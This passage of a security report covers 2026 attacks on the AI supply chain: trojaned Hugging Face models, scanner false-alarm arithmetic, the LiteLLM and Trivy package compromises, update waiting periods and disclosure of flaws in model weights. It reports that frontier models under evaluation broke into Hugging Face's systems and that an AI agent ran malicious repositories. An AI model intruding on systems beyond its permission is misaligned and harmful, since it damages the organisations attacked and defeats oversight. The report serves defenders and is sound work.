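Five hours later, the account returned under a new name with a fake Mistral model. This one contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

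The Python files were the more serious threat because PyTorch's default settings block the pickle files and the usual template software blocks the attempted escape.

The stolen data went to a repository on Hugging Face. A download machine's firewall has to allow connections to the hub, so it could have let the data through. Giving the pipeline a read-only hub token wouldn't have prevented the upload, because the malware carried the attacker's own token. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from the hub but blocking uploads. In the pipeline described earlier, the job that first loads a model has no network access, so the malware couldn't have sent anything.

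Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories in this case, but only two were fake models. Nine contained malformed files that the agent used to test how a tokenizer loads, and two were for storing stolen data. So a count of "malicious repositories" can overstate how many models a user might have loaded by mistake.

### Why nearly every alarm would be false

These are the shares of models, repositories or files that the larger scans counted:

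| Scan | Examined | Counted | Share | Meaning of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | More than 705,000 models | 91 | 1 in 7,700 | Malicious |
| Protect AI, 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 | 1 in 27 | Flagged as unsafe or suspicious |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | 77,974 files | 23 | 1 in 3,400 | Flagged, then confirmed by hand |
| Malspark, 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 | 1 in 45,000 | Malicious |

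These results don't form a trend because the scans covered different formats and looked for different attacks. All of them found that confirmed attacks are rare, which makes it hard to build a useful scanner for a whole hub.

Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious GGUF repositories and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The number of false alarms is

0.01 × (226,310 − 5) ≈ 2,263.

The share of alarms that are real is

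5 / (5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.2%.

With an error rate of 1%, only about one alarm in 450 would be right. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, one person would need more than nine working weeks to find the five real ones, and by then the hub would have thousands of new models. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 45,000 harmless repositories.

Running a second scanner on the flagged files helps if the two scanners make unrelated mistakes. If the second also has a 1% error rate, about 23 false alarms would remain alongside the five real ones, so 18% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, both scanners may well flag the same unusual but harmless file.

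Scanning a group of models where attacks are more common also makes a larger share of the alarms correct. In July, Stokel-Walker counted about 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with a similar label. If all five malicious repositories were in a group of that size, the same scanner would raise about 65 false alarms, and 7% of its alarms would be correct. This estimate is rough because the July count wasn't limited to GGUF.

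A scanner that would overwhelm Hugging Face's staff with false alarms can still be practical for a single operator. An operator that tries 50 GGUF repositories a year would get a false alarm about once every two years from the scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate. Nearly all its alarms would still be false, but the operator could block every flagged file and have somebody check it.

### What the counts leave out

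Malspark identified five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, but the true number could be much higher. The expected total is about the number found divided by the share of malicious repositories that the scan detects. Five findings would therefore imply about 10 malicious repositories if the scan detects half of them, and about 100 if it detects one in twenty. That share can't be determined from the scan results alone.

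For the hub as a whole, s is probably well below 1. Malspark's tool checks chat templates and looks for hidden data in GGUF files, so it wouldn't detect a Python script like the one in the fake Qwen2 models. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners, in turn, missed Malspark's five. File size may be part of the reason. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan only covers files under 2 GB, and a 9-billion-parameter model like Mir2k's takes up more than 4 GB even at four bits per weight.

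A scan on one day also misses whatever the hub has already removed. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days before Malspark's scan, so they couldn't appear in its total. Outsiders can't scan private repositories. Removing a model from one site also doesn't remove copies from others. On November 29, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, a separate service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched that of the malicious file.

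None of these scans tested for behaviour planted in the weights. A program can read a chat template in a fraction of a second, but looking for a hidden trigger requires running the model. Even at one GPU-hour per repository, testing 3.27 million repositories would cost about $13 million at $4 an hour, and the results would still be incomplete. Nobody knows how common such backdoors are on public hubs, and the small number of malicious files found is not evidence either way.

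### Downloads and infections

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and an automated system may do so every time it starts a new machine. The count for the five repositories had risen to 2,807 by November 28, the day after Malspark published its findings, and some of the later downloads may have come from curious researchers.

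Many of the Mir2k downloads could also have happened before November 26, while the template was still clean. Even after that date, a computer could be infected only if its user ran the command that the model printed. The number of infected computers could be anywhere from zero to a substantial fraction of the downloads.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared among Hugging Face's top trending repositories and was downloaded more than 200,000 times before its removal. Users could not rely on its popularity as a sign that it was genuine. The repository contained a script that fetched an infostealer, but only if a Windows user ran it, so the download count is not a reliable estimate of how many users lost data.

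The fake Qwen2 campaign provides better evidence of actual infections. Its repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, and Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The malware was clearly running on some servers, but the income works out at about 16 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads led to little or no mining. The income is weaker evidence about theft or remote control, because the attacker might have quietly taken over servers without mining on them.

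## Reported attacks on build tools and packages, and how long to wait before updating

The five malicious repositories in Malspark's scan had fewer than 3,000 downloads in total. In March 2026, two malicious versions of one ordinary Python package had more than 119,000 downloads in a few hours.

The LiteLLM package is an open-source gateway that lets a company's software reach more than 100 AI services through one interface. It keeps their keys in one database, so an attacker who takes over a LiteLLM server gets every key. Attackers published malicious versions of the package in March and October 2026.

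### March: credentials stolen through a security scanner

The March attack started with Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's GitHub workflows in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access through those.

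On March 19, they published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered two GitHub actions that other projects use to install and run Trivy. In the main action, they moved 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious commits, so a workflow that had used the same version for years now ran the attackers' code. They copied the original authors' names, dates and messages onto these commits. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and access tokens, then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

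LiteLLM's pipeline used the scanner Trivy without pinning a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives two other causes: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing releases were stored there permanently. The compromised scanner could therefore read those passwords, even though scanning doesn't require them.

At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They didn't touch the source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed recent changes there would have found nothing wrong. Both versions searched for credentials and sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that started the malware whenever any Python program ran on the machine.

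LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user's report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable, both because PyPI did the blocking and because the figure fits the number of downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, but 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, they come to about 780 a minute, and PyPI concludes from this that 40% to 50% of installations had no pinned version.

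Operators were not affected if they had pinned version 1.82.6 or earlier, installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub, or used the company's hosted service. The official container image was also safe because its developers had pinned everything in it. Some operators were exposed without choosing to install LiteLLM, because other packages, such as agent frameworks, install it automatically.

The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected, and Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* reports 434,000 exposed pipelines. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that others still need to verify, so they aren't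 a count of break-ins. The number of pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads. Some of the difference could come from companies that keep their own copies of PyPI packages, where one download can supply many pipelines.

### October: the project's own pipeline published the malware

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline and stopped storing a permanent PyPI password. PyPI instead issued the pipeline a short-lived credential for each release, so an attacker could no longer steal a token and upload a package from elsewhere. In October, an attacker took control of the pipeline itself.

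*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when somebody at the company mistakenly published a settings file containing the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

The attacker used the key on October 10, more than four months later. The agent system held a GitHub token so that it could propose code changes. The system needed only narrow permissions, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker used the token to run workflows that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, independently found traces of these workflows. The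 attacker had everything needed to publish a release for 11 days, and nobody at LiteLLM noticed.

The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline build from a malicious repository. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule. Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so that any two engineers could approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to request the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, though more conspicuously.

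The pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0 and published it on October 21. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, says the version was available on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and as container images from 11:46 to 14:20. It was early morning in California, and the images stayed up an hour longer because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

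*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises an analysis of the malware by the security company SafeDep. The malware stole cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and the AI keys in LiteLLM's database, and installed a backdoor. Like the March version, it ran at the start of every Python program. The installer is a Python program and would start the malware again, so the Korean summary recommends deleting the malicious file before reinstalling LiteLLM.

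Earlier versions were safe, as was the separate release for LiteLLM's enterprise customers. The official container images, which had been safe in March, were malicious in October under four tags, including `latest` and `main-stable`. An operator who trusted the official image because of March would have been infected unless they had pinned its hash. Checking the signature would not have revealed the attack, because the signature was genuine.

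### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled Hugging Face could alter models as well as packages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that somebody broke into part of the company's production systems in July 2026.

The attack began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes datasets automatically, and two weaknesses in that process let the dataset run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then took full control of the machine, collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI models under evaluation carried out the intrusion, and *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) identifies them as frontier models.

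The attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or apps, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. When it published this account on July 16, it was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' data. It advised all users to replace their access tokens.

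The company's own investigation found "no evidence" of changes to public models, which is a weaker statement than the one about packages. Operators who had recorded a model's hash before July could check for changes themselves by downloading the same commit again and comparing hashes. A waiting period wouldn't have helped them detect tampering, since an attacker inside the hub might have altered files that were years old.

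Hugging Face tried to use hosted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It recommends that other companies choose and test an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need one.

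### What can go wrong if an operator updates late

Operators could have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases by waiting a day before installing any new version. But a new version may fix a flaw that attackers already know about, and waiting then gives them more time to exploit it.

Three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, made the `trust_remote_code` setting unreliable. According to Mascellino, the library checked for custom code and loaded it at separate times, so a malicious repository could pass the check and still run its Python code, even if the user had refused permission. One of the attacks required changing the repository in the 0.3 seconds between the library's two requests for files. Pinning a commit should prevent that attack, because both requests would then return the same files.

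The security company Zafran reported two of the flaws on March 19, and Hugging Face released a fixed version, 0.38.0, on May 1. Zafran published the full details on July 27, so anyone who updated within twelve weeks of the fix was protected before attackers could read them. However, brief public notices in May had revealed that the flaws existed. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. The broadband operator's ban on Python files would have blocked these attacks even in an old version of Diffusers.

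A flaw in an inference server is usually more urgent because attackers don't have to wait for the operator to download anything. In 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-62164) in how the server handled embeddings, the lists of numbers that some users send instead of text. A crafted request could crash the server and possibly run code on it. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz found that an attacker could take over some Ollama servers by making them download a crafted model (CVE-2024-37032). Ollama didn't require a password by default, so anyone who could reach a server could try the attack.

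LiteLLM had a similar problem in April 2026. A flaw in how it checked users' keys (CVE-2026-42208) let strangers send commands to its database. According to Penligent, the security company Sysdig saw the first targeted attempts to exploit it about 36 hours after the advisory appeared in widely used vulnerability lists. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes a security specialist who noted that the attackers went straight for the stored AI keys, which suggests they knew how LiteLLM was built.

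LiteLLM announced that the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6, the last clean version before the March attack, which the company had advised worried users to pin. An operator who followed this advice in March and kept the pin avoided the malware but was open to attack through the database a month later.

Thirty-six hours is the figure from a single case. The security company VulnCheck counted 159 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first quarter of 2025. Attackers had exploited about 28% of them within a day of publication, so when attackers want to use a flaw, they are often faster than a company that updates once a week. The chance that any new flaw will be exploited within a day is much lower than 28%, because the count leaves out the far larger number of flaws that nobody exploits.

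Users may have less time than before to install security fixes. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that AI agents can turn a published fix into a working attack before users have had time to install it. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. LiteLLM therefore now releases fixes for its most severe flaws in a private registry first, and publishes them for everyone later. This helps organisations that use the registry, but everyone else gets the fix at the same time as attackers and has to install it quickly.

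### Calculating a waiting period

Suppose an operator installs every new version h hours after its publication. The expected loss per year is

L(h) = m × S(h) × C + u × E(h) × D.

Here m is the number of malicious releases per year among the packages the operator uses, S(h) is the chance that such a release is still undetected after h hours, and C is the cost of installing one. Similarly, u is the number of urgent flaws per year, E(h) is the chance that somebody exploits such a flaw on the operator's machines within h hours of the fix, and D is the cost of that exploit. A longer wait makes S(h) smaller and E(h) larger.

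The LiteLLM attacks give a first estimate of S(h). The October release was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the March releases for 2 hours and 32 minutes. After one hour, the releases from both months were still available, so S is 1. After two hours, only the March releases were left, so S is 0.5. After three hours, S is 0, and waiting longer seems only to increase the danger from flaws.

Two cases are far too few to justify a three-hour rule. By the formula used earlier for clean test runs, the true share of malicious releases that stay available for more than three hours could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. In the same March campaign, the attackers also published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, and PyPI took longer to block those.

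| Malicious release | Available for |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI (October) | 1 h 44 min |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI (March) | 2 h 32 min |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images (October) | 2 h 34 min |
| Trivy 0.69.4 program (March) | 3 h 20 min |
| telnyx on PyPI (March) | 3 h 42 min |
| Altered action that installs Trivy (March) | 4 h 1 min |
| Altered action that runs Trivy (March) | 11 h 57 min |

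All seven were gone within twelve hours, so waiting one day looks safer than waiting three hours and is still shorter than the 36 hours of the LiteLLM flaw. However, at least five of the seven come from one campaign, and the sample includes only attacks that somebody noticed quickly.

For a rough calculation, suppose the broadband operator expects one malicious release and two urgent flaws a year, and that each successful attack costs $100,000. The percentages in this table are guesses that fit the cases above and allow for some malware staying hidden for weeks.

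| Wait | Malware still undetected | Flaw exploited | Expected loss from malware | Expected loss from flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 1 day | 10% | 2% | $10,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| 3 days | 8% | 10% | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| 14 days | 5% | 30% | $5,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |

Nearly all the benefit of waiting comes on the first day. Waiting two more days saves $2,000 in malware losses but adds $16,000 in losses from flaws. Those two days would be worthwhile only if malicious releases were more than eight times as common as the operator assumed, or if the flaws were much harder to exploit.

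Many flaws are harder to exploit. If strangers can't reach a program, E(h) stays close to zero for a long time, so waiting two weeks adds little risk. An operator can wait that long to update a formatting tool that runs only on their own code, but not to update a gateway that accepts requests from the internet. Using the same waiting period for every package is simpler but wasteful.

Suppose security fixes can skip the wait and the operator installs them before anyone exploits the flaw, but 5% of malicious releases also get in this way. The total loss is then $14,500 with a one-day wait, $12,600 with three days and $9,750 with fourteen. The exception makes almost no difference to a one-day wait, but it makes a two-week wait affordable. If a quarter of malicious releases got in through the exception instead, they alone would cost $25,000 a year, and the operator would do better with a one-day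 wait and no exception.

### When waiting doesn't help

A waiting period works only if somebody else discovers the malware first. In March, people noticed the malware in LiteLLM because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Trend Micro argues that without the bug, the malware might have gone on stealing credentials unnoticed.

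An attacker can also make malware do nothing at first. If it stays inactive for 14 days, an operator who waits three days will install it, as will anyone else who waits less than 14 days. In the example, S(h) would stay at 100% for all three days, provided nobody found the malware by reading the code. The operator would lose $100,000 a year to malware and another $20,000 to flaws, which is worse than the $100,000 total loss without a waiting period.

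On developers' own machines, the malicious Trivy program installed a small script that regularly checked an outside server for further instructions. On March 20, the server returned a link to a joke video, but by March 22 it was supplying new malware. Anyone who had tested Trivy on the first day and watched only this script would have seen nothing harmful, much like a pipeline that inspected the GGUF trojan before its template changed.

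Still, a long delay has drawbacks for the attacker, because researchers get more time to read the code and operators may replace the package with a newer version before the code acts. Most of the code in the LiteLLM and Trivy attacks acted at once, probably because the attackers wanted fresh credentials for the next attack. PyPI describes attackers using each set of stolen tokens to compromise more packages, which yields more tokens. If waiting periods become common, though, attackers will have more reason to add a delay.

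Waiting could also become less effective if everyone did it. Thirteen users reported the March release to PyPI, and some of them presumably noticed the problem because they had already installed it. If all users waited three days, there would be no such reports during that time. Security companies reduce this problem by scanning new PyPI packages without waiting for victims. In the telnyx case, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block. But scanners are worst at finding quiet, delayed malware, which a waiting period also misses.

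Attackers may also be able to make new code look old. The altered Trivy tags kept their old version numbers, and the commits carried dates from as early as 2021, so a rule based on either would have let them through. PyPI had a related gap because it let projects add new files to releases that were years old. Since July 2026, according to a PyPI announcement quoted by Willison, it has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap.

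Only pinning by commit or hash would have kept the altered tags out, and not in every case. According to the Trivy advisory in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, users who had pinned a safe commit of the main action from before April 2025 could still get the malicious installer, because the action then fetched the separate installer by tag. An operator therefore also has to pin the components that a pinned component downloads.

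### Three policies compared

Companies generally follow one of three policies. Some install every update immediately. Others pin exact versions and have a person approve each change, or impose a waiting period with an exception for security fixes. The events of 2026 would have affected them differently:

| Policy | Malicious LiteLLM releases, March and October | LiteLLM database flaw, April | LiteLLM billing bug, July |
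|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate updates | Installed if the pipeline checked for updates during those hours | Fixed before the advisory | Installed |
| Pinned, with human approval | Avoided unless someone approved the update within hours | Exposed until someone approved the fix | Avoided unless someone approved the update that week |
| Three-day wait, security fixes exempt | Avoided | Fixed soon after the advisory | Installed after three days |

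Immediate updating worked best against the April flaw because LiteLLM released the fixed version before it published the advisory, so some operators were protected before they knew about the problem. But updating immediately also exposes operators to every ordinary bug in a new release. LiteLLM reports that from July 4 to 10, versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 disrupted the reuse of earlier prompts for some users of Claude Code, which doubled or tripled their daily costs. In September, version 1.100.0 repeatedly crashed one customer's servers. The developers took several days to fix each bug, so a three-day wait would probably not have avoided either. The operator's own tests and canary release protect better against such bugs, provided that somebody measures cost and memory use as well as the answers.

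Pinning versions and having a person approve each update protects well against unexpected changes. It protected users of LiteLLM's official image in March. The attack on Trivy also didn't affect Aqua Security's commercial product, because the company reviews each open-source version before adding it and the product lags behind the open-source releases. Pins must include hashes to work. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` lists only names and version numbers, whereas a proper lock file also records a hash for every package.

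The weakness of this policy is that an urgent fix waits for two weeks if the only engineer who approves updates is on holiday. An approver can also be misled by checking only the repository. In March, the malicious code was in the package on PyPI but not in the project's repository, so reading the changes on GitHub would not have revealed it. To reassure its users afterwards, LiteLLM compared each earlier package with the source code it should have come from. A pipeline can make the same comparison before each approval.

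A waiting period that exempts security updates takes less attention. The installers uv and pip can refuse packages newer than a set age, and PyPI gives three days as an example. Dependabot and Renovate let security updates skip the wait by default. LiteLLM also planned to add a waiting period to its pipeline after March. If the pipeline had already waited a day before installing new versions of Trivy, the malicious program would have been gone by then.

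The exception needs a narrow definition, or attackers will use it. A bot should apply it only when a source separate from the package has published a security advisory, and should then install the lowest version the advisory lists as fixed, not the newest one. On October 14, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that LiteLLM users should patch immediately. Anyone who did so by installing the newest version between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC on October 21 got the malware.

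The broadband operator could reasonably wait one day before updating programs that strangers can reach and two weeks before updating internal tools. Security fixes would skip these waits but still go through the scan, the tests and the short canary release, which together took a few hours for Wednesday's server patch. New model weights can also wait two weeks, because they rarely fix anything urgent and the old weights keep working.

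The operator can also reduce C, the cost of installing malware, which helps however long the malware stays hidden. Both LiteLLM attacks succeeded because a stolen or exposed credential gave access to far more than it needed to. The broadband operator's gates already run without credentials or network access, which would have defeated a malicious scanner like Trivy 0.69.4. Programs such as LiteLLM can't work without keys, but the operator can give each key a spending limit and restrict the addresses the server may contact. It should also record which version ran on which machine and which keys were there, so that it knows what to replace if an update turns out to be malicious.

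## Whether warnings reach the people who run the models

An operator with good records can find every machine that ran a bad update, but only after learning that the update was bad. For ordinary software, operators usually learn this from public databases and tools that automatically match the entries to installed software, but much of that system doesn't work for model weights.

### How a warning travels for ordinary software

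Suppose an operator was running LiteLLM 1.82.6 in April 2026, when the flaw in its database became public. A warning would normally reach the operator in six steps:

1. Somebody finds the flaw and reports it to the developers, usually in private so that they have time to prepare a fix.
2. An organisation authorised by the CVE Program (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives the flaw a number, in this case CVE-2026-42208, so that everyone can tell which flaw a notice is about.
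3. A public database publishes an advisory, a notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. One such database is OSV, and OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* explains that its format ties each flaw to exact package versions or commit hashes. Here the affected versions are 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.
4. A program compares the advisory with the operator's bill of materials and finds LiteLLM 1.82.6 on the list.
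5. The program alerts the operator, or an update bot proposes the fixed version.
6. Suppliers whose products contain LiteLLM state whether the flaw affects them. A product that includes the package but never starts its server might be safe. A common format for these statements is VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which programs can read.

No operator could check by hand which new warnings apply to its software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a count by Cisco engineer Jerry Gamblin of 174 new CVEs a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants said that AI tools for finding flaws were adding work at every stage, including for the people who receive the warnings.

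The sixth step matters more as the number of alerts grows, because it lets operators dismiss the ones that don't concern them. A pilot that began on April 1 is testing how suppliers can add this information to the official records, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026).

This system covers most of the software around a model. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists PyPI, npm, GitHub Actions and several Linux distributions among the sources of flaws recorded in its format. An operator who keeps a bill of materials for the inference server's container image can therefore expect to hear about most published flaws in that image.

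### Why weights are harder to match

Software packages have version numbers in a fixed order, so a warning can cover every affected release with one range. Models have no agreed numbering, and their files can change while the name stays the same.

A commit hash solves this problem for the original repository, and OSV's format could in principle list the affected commits. PURL, a standard way to write a component's name and version, already has a format for Hugging Face models that uses the commit hash as the version. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) list PURL among the main topics of a workshop with more than 250 participants, though the participants were mostly concerned with ordinary software.

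The commit hash doesn't help with quantized or fine-tuned copies, which have different hashes and often different names. Publishers on Hugging Face can add a tag that names the base model, but the tag is optional. A scanner can often recognise a software library inside a larger product because the library's files are still there, but fine-tuning can change every number in a model, so there may be no unchanged file to recognise.

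### Whether bad behaviour counts as a vulnerability

Even a perfectly identified model may not qualify for a CVE number. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE to an individual model is wrong in most cases, because the vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the weights.

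NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in the answer, but the CVE Program's AI working group holds a similar view. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group has drafted a guide to when AI flaws should get CVE numbers and emphasised that most problems arise in the applications, not in the models.

That view makes sense when a change to the software would fix the problem. If a chatbot follows instructions in an email to issue refunds, its developers can remove its permission to issue them. If a loader runs code hidden in a pickle, its developers can restrict the loader.

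NVIDIA's position makes less sense for a backdoor in the weights, an exception that its wording "in most cases" allows for. Updating the inference server would not remove the backdoor, and operators would need to know exactly which files to replace. An identifier for the affected weights would be as useful to them as a CVE number is for a package.

Ordinary bad behaviour is harder to classify. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, points out that models don't have distinct exploited and non-exploited states. In the quantization experiments described earlier, for example, an unaltered Llama model wrote code with a detectable flaw 28.5% of the time, and nobody would publish an advisory about that. If an update raised the figure to 40%, somebody would have to decide which test to judge it by and whether the increase was large enough to warrant an advisory.

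Giving every prompt that gets past a model's refusals its own vulnerability number could also be impractical, because an operator might receive thousands of alerts and have no better version of the model to install.

### Reporting a flaw in a model

The usual way to report a software flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and both wait until a fix is ready before publishing the details. This works well for a hosted model, but the maker of an open-weight model doesn't know who most of the operators are, so it has to warn them publicly, and attackers can read the same notice.

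*FLARE-AI* describes Vultron, a formal procedure for coordinating disclosure among several suppliers and other affected parties. The procedure could help a model's maker work with the main hubs and the best-known publishers of quantized copies, but it can't include operators nobody knows about.

Finders also need somewhere to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors:

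| Policy | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| States which AI problems people may report | 17% |
| Accepts security reports but doesn't mention AI | 44% |
| Rejects reports about AI, or has no reporting channel | 39% |

The last group includes the 36% of vendors with no channel. Most vendors in the first group were model providers, so an operator's own supplier may do better than the average suggests. The study covers AI companies in general and didn't focus on publishers of open weights.

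The best-known database of AI flaws, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), is small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public entries in it, 13 numbered for 2022 and 27 for 2023. At this year's rate, the CVE system adds 40 entries in less than six hours. AVID also concentrates on flaws that arise during development and doesn't currently cover deployment, so an operator can't use it in place of OSV.

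### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

The most direct evidence on whether warnings reach users comes from models that already have warnings. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines the 16,977 Hugging Face models that a Protect AI database had flagged by January 2026. The flags covered three threats: code that runs when a model loads, unsafe operations that run when it answers, and backdoors built into its architecture.

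The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name and found 3,757 of the names, or 22.1%, in at least one repository. They then looked for packages built from those repositories. On Hugging Face, they used base-model tags to find derivatives and searched the code of Spaces, the web applications the site hosts.

They also followed one model along all four routes. It is a small classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It has been downloaded more than 655,000 times and is flagged for code execution through pickle.

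| Route | All flagged models | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories | 594 references in 449 repositories |
| Packages, mostly container images | 185 packages from 111 repositories | Container images from five repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419, with 22,963 downloads | 24, with 11,925 downloads |
| Web applications | 1,239 | 82 |

One of the 449 repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office work. Its Hugging Face plugin refers to the model, and the project publishes container images built from that code. On the third route, only four of the 24 derivatives had moved from the older pickle format to safetensors. Some of the 82 web applications load the model directly, so any code in the pickle could run on Hugging Face's servers.

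These numbers measure how widely the names of flagged models have spread, not how many people are in danger. The Activepieces plugin is written in TypeScript, and TypeScript programs don't normally open pickle files, so the plugin may only send text to a copy of the model that someone else hosts. In that case, its container images would contain the model's name but not the model.

Test models also inflate the counts. The most frequently named model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automatic software tests, with 976 references in 350 repositories. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that weren't tests, 817 of the original 5,040 repositories remained. The smaller number is probably a better guide to how many projects could load a flagged model, although it leaves out projects in other languages.

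A flag also doesn't prove that a model is malicious. YOLO11, the flagged model with the most derivatives (100), comes from the developers of the Ultralytics library. Its flag may be a false alarm, since ModelScan, the open-source scanner behind the database, flagged some harmless models in the PickleBall experiment.

Nguyen and colleagues then found 553 places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard. In another 261, a safeguard existed but the programmer had switched it off or not specified it. The remaining 20 involved Keras and TensorFlow models.

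Some of the 261 are probably safe, because the study counts PyTorch loading calls that don't specify the weights-only mode, which recent versions of PyTorch use by default.

None of the common coding patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. The method looks for patterns that recur across many projects, so it could miss a few projects that do make these checks. The search also matched only exact names and couldn't cover private code or models from other sites, so the true number of references is probably higher.

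The study's counts show that a warning on a model's page doesn't by itself remove the model from other people's software. They don't show why people still use flagged models. Users may never have seen the warning, or they may have seen it and correctly judged it a false alarm. The counts also don't separate code written before a model was flagged from code written afterwards.

Derivatives need their own warnings, which may differ from the original model's. Only 43 of the 419 derivatives had their own flag, and nobody had scanned most of those made from the example model. Fine-tuning normally loads the old weights and writes a new file, so it wouldn't usually copy malicious code from the original pickle. That code endangers the person who did the fine-tuning, because their machine ran it. But a backdoor in the weights may well survive fine-tuning.

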